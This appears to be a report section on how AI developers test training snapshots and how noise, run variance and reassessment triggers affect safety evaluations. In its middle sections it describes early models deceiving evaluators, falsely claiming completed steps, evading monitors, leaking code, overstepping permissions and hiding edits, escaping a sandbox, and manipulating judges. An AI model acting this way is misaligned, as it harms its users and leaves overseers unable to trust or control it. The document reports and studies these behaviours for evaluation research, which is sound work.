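Anthropic has published a good deal about its intermediate snapshots. In May 2025, it reported that it had tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 during training and given an early one to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found so much strategic deception that it advised against releasing that snapshot, even for use inside the company. Anthropic also reported Apollo's advice, and said that after further training the final version showed the problem much less.

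Anthropic followed a similar procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It tested several snapshots with safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on tests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work, as Anthropic had also seen in earlier Claude 4 models. It therefore included every snapshot's scores in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, and many of the published results for those tests come from the highest-scoring snapshot.

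Reporting the highest score from several snapshots creates the selection effect described in the previous section. If five snapshots are equally capable and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 2.3 points above their average by chance alone. This would be misleading in an advertisement, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it errs on the side of caution, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The combined results also describe a worst case that may match no actual snapshot, since the highest biology and hacking scores can come from different weights.

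Two months later, Anthropic reported results in its card for Claude Mythos Preview from the final snapshot with its safeguards "unless otherwise stated". The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar rule. The final snapshot was already the default for Opus 4.6, so the change in practice is smaller than it may seem. Mythos Preview had important exceptions to the rule.

### Mythos Preview before its internal release

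Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided not to release it generally and instead gave a few partners access for defensive work. Anthropic's staff had been using it for six weeks by then. With earlier models, the company had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. This time it added a 24-hour review before allowing it, because it worried that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company's systems.

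During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the first deployable version, and they could not use it in tools that let it act by itself. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The assessments included replaying a week of real coding requests from employees, checking whether the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and trying to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation.

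The reviewers found no sign of a consistent hidden goal, and the model refused to steal weights even under pressure. They also found that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing a side task without a monitor detecting it. They recommended going ahead, and the first early version became available to staff on February 24, 2026.

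The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with versions before the final one. In one case, the model posted an employee's internal code on a public website against the employee's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation and it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite a warning to be careful. In a third, it found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the edits out of the change history.

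In another incident, a simulated user in a behavioural test told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic's automatic monitoring gives a rough idea of how often such things happened. A completion is one response from the model.

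| Behaviour | How often the monitoring found it | In the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round restrictions to finish a task | under 0.01% of completions | still present, less often |
| Clear dishonesty | under 0.0002% of completions | no clear case |
| Sharing confidential data through public web pages | under 0.0002% of completions | still present |
| Trying to manipulate an AI judge | fewer than 10 cases | none found |

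Rates this low help explain why a one-day review missed the problems. If a model is clearly dishonest in 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million, testers need about 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Even at 0.01%, they would need about 30,000. Likewise, finding no clear case in the final version is good evidence only if the monitoring covered enough completions.

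Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its automated tester had difficulty imitating very long working sessions, which concerned the company most. Only a few people had been allowed to use the model, which limited the variety of tasks, and the short deadline had encouraged reviewers to look for the most blatant failures. In a retrospective, the company concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier snapshot. It still considered the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

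The early versions predated some of the Anthropic training that proved most effective against such behaviour, and the company changed the training several times in response to what it saw. The difference between the early and final versions therefore should not be treated as checkpoint noise. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when little is at stake, but Anthropic has not seen it behave as badly as the early versions did.

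A model can behave badly less often than another and still pose more risk. Anthropic reports that every version of Mythos Preview it used looked safer than Opus 4.6 on tests of the model's inclinations. The early versions could still do more harm, because they were more capable and staff trusted them with more.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI introduced a similar gate after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models seriously misbehaved while attempting very hard hacking problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" and an initial period of restricted use before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, lists the gate among the precautions the company took because Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without guidance. The card's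 account of internal deployment gives neither a pass mark nor the length of the restricted period, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the gate was.

Some of the card's findings do come from several points in training. Astra became better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning as reinforcement learning went on, a trend OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. This could make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable. Testing only the final snapshot would not have linked the change to reinforcement learning.

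Tests of intermediate checkpoints also revealed a flaw in a biology evaluation. The model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many were right. A variable name in the test software contained "single_true", and some checkpoints correctly inferred from it that there was only one right answer. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for that reason.

Comparisons with older models need more care because, as OpenAI warns, its figures for models already on the market may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The tests also change. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round an automatic reviewer's decision in 5% of trials. An appendix added on September 22 reports 7.3%, but on a slightly updated version of the test, so the two figures don't by themselves show that Sol became less obedient.

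Other measurements gave similar results when repeated. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write a new final turn, and used a monitor model to flag seriously misaligned actions. On 54,218 tasks, Astra had 34 flagged actions and Sol had 73. If the flags are independent, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 10, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain it. On a second set of 50,319 tasks, Sol's rate was 0.131%, compared with 0.135% on the first. These results are good evidence about the two versions OpenAI tested, although the monitor may have made the same kinds of mistake both times.

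Such results can go out of date quickly. OpenAI published five safety documents for this family of models in 75 days:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Document |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | system card |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | appendix to the Astra card |
| October 7 | updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | separate card |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | addendum to the Astra card |
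| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | system card |

The third of these, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), appeared 15 days after the two models' first results. The models kept their names, but OpenAI wrote new sections on jailbreaks, health and alignment for the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the same main subjects for Terra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on internal deployment.

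### What outside evaluators received

Outside evaluators usually work before the release, when the developer may still be changing the model. The table shows what some of them received.

| Evaluator | Model | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4 | early snapshot |
| Cybersecurity testers | Claude Mythos Preview | early snapshot |
| Andon Labs | Claude Mythos Preview | earlier versions |
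| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | near-final version, for three days |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | pre-release checkpoints, with and without safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra | not specified |
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | one checkpoint with several sets of safeguards |

Results from an early version can be too high or too low for the final one. The cybersecurity testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours. The final version could presumably do at least as much. Anthropic treats the results as a lower limit because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing.

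The alignment results are harder to apply to the final model. Andon Labs, which has models compete in simulated settings, told earlier versions of Mythos Preview to pursue a single goal and found them more aggressive than Opus 4.6. This aggression is an exception to Anthropic's general description of a safer model, and later training may or may not have removed it. Anthropic also used an earlier version to compare Mythos Preview with competitors' models, and expects the final version to be more robust.

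Apollo's work on Astra shows that testing a representative snapshot may not be enough to judge a model's alignment. OpenAI describes the snapshot Apollo received as near-final and representative. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in up to half of Apollo's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the three-day limit on its work, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about alignment in either direction.

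The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had little time for testing. It found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out. Changing the instructions for the same model had a far larger effect than most of the seed and checkpoint effects in this report.

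SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gives the most detailed timetable in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio says it received access on October 26, 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings on October 30, and received updated release candidates on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch.

SecureBio tests whether models refuse requests for help evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. With external filters switched off, earlier OpenAI checkpoints had refused every request, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused 100%. All the variants with full production safeguards refused every request.

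SecureBio describes the variants as having the same underlying checkpoint and different safeguards, so this large difference in refusals would not be a difference between checkpoints. It is not obvious how the model's own refusals could change so much without new weights. One possibility is a setting like the one OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra, which it trained to refuse more borderline biology requests when the company turns on a stricter mode. Scores on a virology test ranged only from about 59% to 62% across four variants. A capability result from one configuration would therefore have been a fair guide to the others, but a refusal rate would not.

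### The missing scores

Calculating checkpoint noise for one of these models requires its scores on the same test at perhaps 20 late checkpoints, and calculating seed variance requires scores from several complete training runs. Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish either set of scores. When they compare an early snapshot with a final one, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, the difference in scores includes the effects of whatever they deliberately changed in between.

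The error ranges in the cards describe uncertainty about only one set of weights. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 91.5% of a set of hacking-related jailbreaks, with a 95% range of 88.4% to 94.4%. That range would be no wider if a model from a second training run had resisted 80%.

Anthropic's remark that snapshots of Opus 4.6 had different strengths comes closest to direct evidence that snapshots differ, but without the individual scores, outsiders can't tell whether those differences were real or due to chance. Outsiders can check this for open projects such as OLMo, because anyone can download and test their intermediate checkpoints.

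### When a change requires new tests

Laws and company policies specify when a developer has to reassess a model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, is binding. The table lists what triggers a reassessment under the code, the California act, and the named versions of three companies' safety frameworks.

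| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the model's risks | update its report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's law, 2025 | a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one | publish a transparency report by the time of release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report | publish how the model changes the risk analysis |
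| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | a new frontier model, a change that makes earlier reports inapplicable, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | assess the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | a new frontier model, or a later version with important new capabilities or much better performance | carry out a risk assessment |

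The EU code goes furthest, covering material changes in a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and the tools it can use. It mentions further post-training as a possible cause. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The code also calls for lighter tests at set points during development and, with some exceptions, an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months.

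California's law leaves more to the developer. Large companies must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Anthropic's policy once had numerical triggers, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, but its current wording relies on judgement.

Mythos Preview clearly met Anthropic's trigger, and the company published an update to its risk analysis. But Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. It had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it relied partly on that assessment for Opus 5. It still tested Opus 5 and found no new cause for concern. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-6 Luna. It skipped the tests for the most dangerous level of biological capability because Luna had scored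 lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the level below.

This saves time, and it is sensible when the gap in capability is large. When two models are close, chance can determine which one scores higher, and therefore whether the developer does a further assessment. Any trigger based on capability is also somewhat circular, because the developer has to test the new version before deciding whether it needs testing.

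The larger weakness is that a trigger based only on capability would probably have missed the GPT-4o update, which made the model more sycophantic but not notably more capable. The EU code's wording would cover such a change if it affected a serious enough risk, but someone would first have to measure the behaviour, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

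## What a test of one snapshot can establish

If a developer releases exactly the weights it tested, other seeds are irrelevant to that release. Another seed might have produced a model that answered more harmful requests, but nobody will use that model. The developer can copy the tested weights exactly, so one test covers every copy. This is the best argument for testing a single snapshot, and it is right for many purposes. For a claim about the released weights, testing more prompts is a better use of money than a second training run.

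*New Report* (2026), a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Like Miller's formula, the report separates variation between questions from variation within each question. Neither kind of variation includes differences between training runs, but a claim about finished weights does not need to account for those differences.

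The argument assumes that people will use the weights under the same conditions as the test. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated jailbreak method against Llama 3.1 8B in several set-ups. It succeeded on 77% of requests with the format Meta recommends, 71% when the weights were rounded to 8-bit numbers, and 47% without the system prompt. The 6-point drop from rounding may be noise, but the 30-point drop from removing the system prompt probably isn't.

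### No failures in n trials

Suppose that a snapshot fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Beyer and colleagues recommend a two-sided version of the same calculation, which leaves 2.5% on each side and gives a limit of 3.7/n when there are no failures.

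By one count, the usual public sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts. A perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3% for the smallest sets and 0.6% for the largest. The uncertainty is greater when the measured failure rate is near 50%. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% range for its true failure rate is 41.7% to 58.3%.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a trial. Twenty answers to each of 50 prompts make 1,000 answers, but if the model always treats a given prompt the same way, those answers count as only 50 independent trials. The limit for new prompts is then 6% instead of 0.3%. The limit also doubles if the judge catches only half of the failures. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.3 million answers and found that the gap between their verdicts varied by up to 24 points from model to model. They recommend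 checking about 100 answers by hand whenever a new attack or defence might confuse the judge.

Attackers are a harder problem, because they choose their own prompts and can try again. If each attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 1,000 trials with no failures cannot rule out a success rate of 0.3%. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that people can often jailbreak leading models just by sampling many answers to one prompt. Most jailbreak research still tests at a temperature of zero, where repeating a prompt normally gives the same answer and so cannot show whether another sample would succeed.

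### When the weights change after the test

Developers often test one version of a model and release a slightly later one, as OpenAI did with o1. The test result applies to the released version only if the later training did not change the tested behaviour. In Lu and colleagues' small models, a routine stage of post-training reduced refusal by 24 to 32 points.

One proposed protection is to accept a model only if its result is better than the threshold by a safety margin. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the EU code that covers the most capable models, requires such a margin. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that people get round, and capability gains after the assessment. The chapter sets no figure and leaves each developer to justify its own.

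Chance differences between versions set a minimum for the margin. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the rate of non-refusal had a standard deviation of 2.1 points between post-training seeds and 2.7 points between pretraining runs. A tested model and its replacement vary independently by chance, so the difference between their rates has twice the variance of either rate. The margin below is 1.645 standard deviations of that difference. If the difference is normally distributed, it would exceed the margin 5% of the time.

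| What the developer repeats after the test | Standard deviation of the change | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 3.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Pretraining and post-training | 4.9 points | 8.0 points |

These figures come from models with one billion parameters and are meant to illustrate the method, not to recommend a margin. The margin can be much smaller for a later checkpoint of the same run. For example, Heineman and colleagues found checkpoint noise of 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge, which would require a margin of 0.9 points.

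A margin of this kind covers only chance variation. Even an 8-point margin would have been smaller than the losses in Lu and colleagues' experiment, so the developer has to test the final weights after any deliberate change.

Such a retest can be quick if the developer compares the two versions prompt by prompt. Suppose both versions are given the same 1,000 harmful requests. The new version answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 10 that the old one answered, so the refusal rate has fallen by 2 percentage points. If the changes are independent, the standard error of that fall is √(30 + 10) ≈ 6.3 requests, or about 0.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

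Automated tests suit this purpose. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated tests. It cites as advantages that evaluators can run them at scale and apply them in the same way to different models. Expert red-teaming takes longer. If developers had to repeat it after every small change to the weights, releases would be delayed for little benefit, and developers might hesitate to fix minor faults. The European Commission's chapter partly addresses this objection by stating that developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate".

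A reasonable compromise is to give experts a near-final checkpoint, repeat the automated tests on the final weights, and call the experts back if the results have changed. The chapter already requires developers to list foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would no longer hold, and one of these could be a drop of a stated size in an automated test score. The compromise fails for behaviour that no automated test measures. OpenAI, for example, had no automated test for sycophancy in April 2025.

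### Claims about a recipe

Suppose one in ten runs of a recipe produces a bad model, and the developer has a test that always detects one. Testing a single run misses the problem 90% of the time. Testing ten independent runs misses it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the developer needs to test 29 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. The reasoning is the same as for prompts, except that n is now the number of runs. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of the recipe's runs could still be bad after ten good runs, and up to 95% after one good run.

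A test of one snapshot doesn't show how other runs of the same recipe would turn out. This is harmless for the release itself, because the test would have caught the problem if the released model were bad, but it matters to anyone who trains with the recipe again, including the developer preparing the next version. Testing ten checkpoints of one run is no substitute for testing ten runs, because a fault that arose early in the run would probably affect all ten checkpoints.

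A similar calculation applies to average scores. Suppose that a researcher trains R runs, tests C checkpoints from each, and uses Q questions with A answers to each. If every checkpoint gets the same questions, and V stands for the variance from each source, then

squared standard error = V(run)/R + V(checkpoint)/(R × C) + V(question)/Q + V(answer)/(R × C × Q × A)

Which questions are hard also varies between runs, which adds a term that shrinks as R or Q grows, omitted here for simplicity. V(run) is not divided by Q, so adding questions cannot reduce the V(run) term. The table uses the invented figures from the start of the report, a standard deviation of 1 point between runs and half a point between checkpoints. The average score is 70%, the model answers each question once, and two thirds of the variance in single answers lies between questions.

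| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Questions | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.52 |

With one run, the standard error never falls below 1 point, however many questions the test has. Five runs and 1,000 questions still leave a larger error than one run and 100,000 questions, so adding runs does not always reduce the error more than adding questions. But when a comparison of two recipes uses the same questions for both, much of the variance from the questions cancels out, while the variances from the two recipes' runs add up.

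The jailbreak data fit the formula. For one model, the two standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 points combine to √(2.7² + 2.1²), or 3.42 points. The published standard error, calculated from unrounded figures, is 3.44. Dividing 3.44 by √3 gives 1.99 points, which matches the published error for three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each. With 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and removing it would lower the error of 3.44 by less than 0.01.

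Single models can still be useful for comparing recipes despite an error of 3.44 points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that using one model per recipe gave the wrong order in 45% of comparisons between the most similar recipes, but in only 0.6% between the most different. A researcher who expects a small difference therefore needs several runs, but one run per recipe may be enough if the difference turns out to be very large.

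### Cheaper substitutes for a second run

Madaan and colleagues trained each of their 7-billion-parameter models on 256 A100 GPUs. At 4.3 seconds per step, 50,000 steps took about 60 hours, or 15,300 GPU-hours. Testing one checkpoint on 13 benchmarks took eight GPUs three and a half hours, or 28 GPU-hours. One more training run would therefore use as many GPU-hours as testing about 550 checkpoints.

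Those runs were small by current standards. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 700 times as much, or 11 million hours on the same hardware. Few developers would use that much computing just to learn how much their scores vary, so they look for substitutes.

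| Substitute | Differences it can show | Differences it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from the same snapshot | randomness in the answers | all differences in training |
| Last checkpoints of one run | checkpoint noise | how far the run lies from the recipe mean |
| New post-training seeds on one base model | variation from post-training | variation from pretraining |
| Repeated runs of a small version | variation from all stages, at that size | effects that appear only in larger models |

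Sampling new answers from the same model is the easiest way to repeat a test, but the results are easily mistaken for evidence about other training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a study of a method for training models on hard problems, reports that models trained with three different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Repeated tests of the first model would have shown a steady score of about 75% and would not have revealed the second model's failure.

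The last checkpoints of a run have a similar weakness, because they are all measurements of one run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore treats the run as the unit of replication and groups checkpoints by run when calculating standard errors. A researcher who counted 20 checkpoints as 20 runs would report a standard error less than a quarter of the correct size.

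Repeating post-training with new seeds produces new models, and would reveal a failure like the one in *Projected Distillation* if it arose in post-training. How much this approach misses depends on what the researcher measures. For average jailbreak success, the estimated standard error was 2.93 points with four post-training seeds on one base model, and 2.43 points with two base models and one seed each. The ranges around these estimates overlap, so the first error may not actually be larger. But the formula implies that reducing the error to 1 point requires at least eight pretraining runs, however many post-training seeds the researcher adds.

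Repeating the post-training helps even less in determining which jailbreaks work. The pretraining run contributed about 67% of the variation that makes one model's profile an imperfect guide to its recipe, the randomness of the answers 27% and the post-training seed 6%. When only the post-training seed changed, a prompt switched from working at least 90% of the time to working at most 10% of the time just once in about 240,000 comparisons. Between pretraining runs, this happened on 0.2% of prompts, or about seven in the full set.

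*GSLM2* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that generate speech. These models have an encoder, which converts sound into a form the model can use, and a language model trained on the encoder's output. The encoder's pretraining accounted for an estimated 67% to 98% of the variance between training runs, depending on the test. At 98%, a researcher who repeated only the language model's training would see about a seventh of the true standard deviation.

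In BERT, by contrast, a new fine-tuning seed changed the model's answers more than a new pretraining seed did, according to research cited in the jailbreak study. Developers therefore cannot ignore fine-tuning either, and they cannot know in advance which stage matters more for a new test.

Small-scale training runs are the only substitute that repeats the whole recipe. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) shows how to do this with few repeats per configuration. The study trained small models in 16 configurations, one of them five times and the others twice, and pooled the differences between repeats to estimate a standard deviation of 0.0036 in loss between runs. This implies an error of about 0.0018 in a measured effect. An earlier estimate of that error, based on one run per configuration and the assumption that most of the tested design choices made no difference, was 0.0102.

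Pooling assumes that every configuration is equally variable. Two seeds per configuration are too few to test this, and in the earlier jailbreak and capability studies the spread varied a great deal with the training method. Model size is a larger concern, because PolyPythias runs went wrong only at the largest size. Someone who had repeated only the smaller models would have concluded that the recipe was stable.

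### Reporting, and what it costs

A score is more informative if the developer gives the number of runs, checkpoints, questions and answers behind it and says which of these the error range covers. Much of this information takes little effort to publish. *Projected Distillation* specifies that its error ranges cover training seeds in some tables and repeated tests of one checkpoint in others. The paper also warns that repeating a test with no randomness gives a standard deviation of exactly zero, which is not evidence that the score is precise.

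*Beyond statistical significance* (2025) recommends combining two methods where possible. Researchers can estimate how much the choice of questions affects results by resampling existing results, which takes little compute. They can measure variation between models by retraining a few. Using both methods shows which source of variation is larger, and so where more effort would help.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos hold comparisons of recipes to a stricter standard. They regard rerunning the same recipe with a new seed as the control condition, because it shows what differences appear when only the seed changes. By this standard, a comparison based on one run of each recipe has no control.

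The European Commission's chapter requires rigorous evaluations and gives examples of how to demonstrate rigour, such as large samples, tests of statistical significance and repeating an evaluation under different conditions, but none of the examples involves training a second model. This is defensible for rules about releases, because those rules concern particular weights. Official guidance is also still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

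Most developers have enough compute to test several late checkpoints. Based on the GPU-hours Madaan and colleagues report, testing 20 checkpoints would take 560 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the total for the training run. Developers could use the results to estimate the checkpoint noise for a safety margin and to check whether the frozen snapshot is unusual. If it refuses far more often than the checkpoints on either side of it, the developer should test it again with new prompts before relying on the result.

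Beyer and colleagues recommend larger tests but also set out the case against them. The main objection is the amount of computation required. Some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries for each prompt, so larger prompt sets would exclude many university researchers and slow everyone else's work. They add that 50 prompts can be enough to demonstrate a large effect, and they cite work in which 100 well-chosen questions closely predicted a model's score on all of MMLU.

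Shortening a test this way is riskier when comparing models. Madaan and colleagues tried sets of 100 questions chosen by the same method. On HellaSwag, the average score stayed within 2 points of the full result, but the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 to more than 2 points. Jordan's formula predicts this tenfold increase for a test with a hundredth of the questions, so careful selection had not reduced the noise. Among the 14 strongest models, the short test reversed the order of 15% to 31% of pairs, depending on how the researchers calculated the score.

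The broadest objection is that machine learning has advanced quickly despite noisy measurements. This is a fair point about research, where the next people to try a method that succeeded by luck will find that it works less well and abandon it. It is less reassuring about releases, because a developer cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded, although it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.
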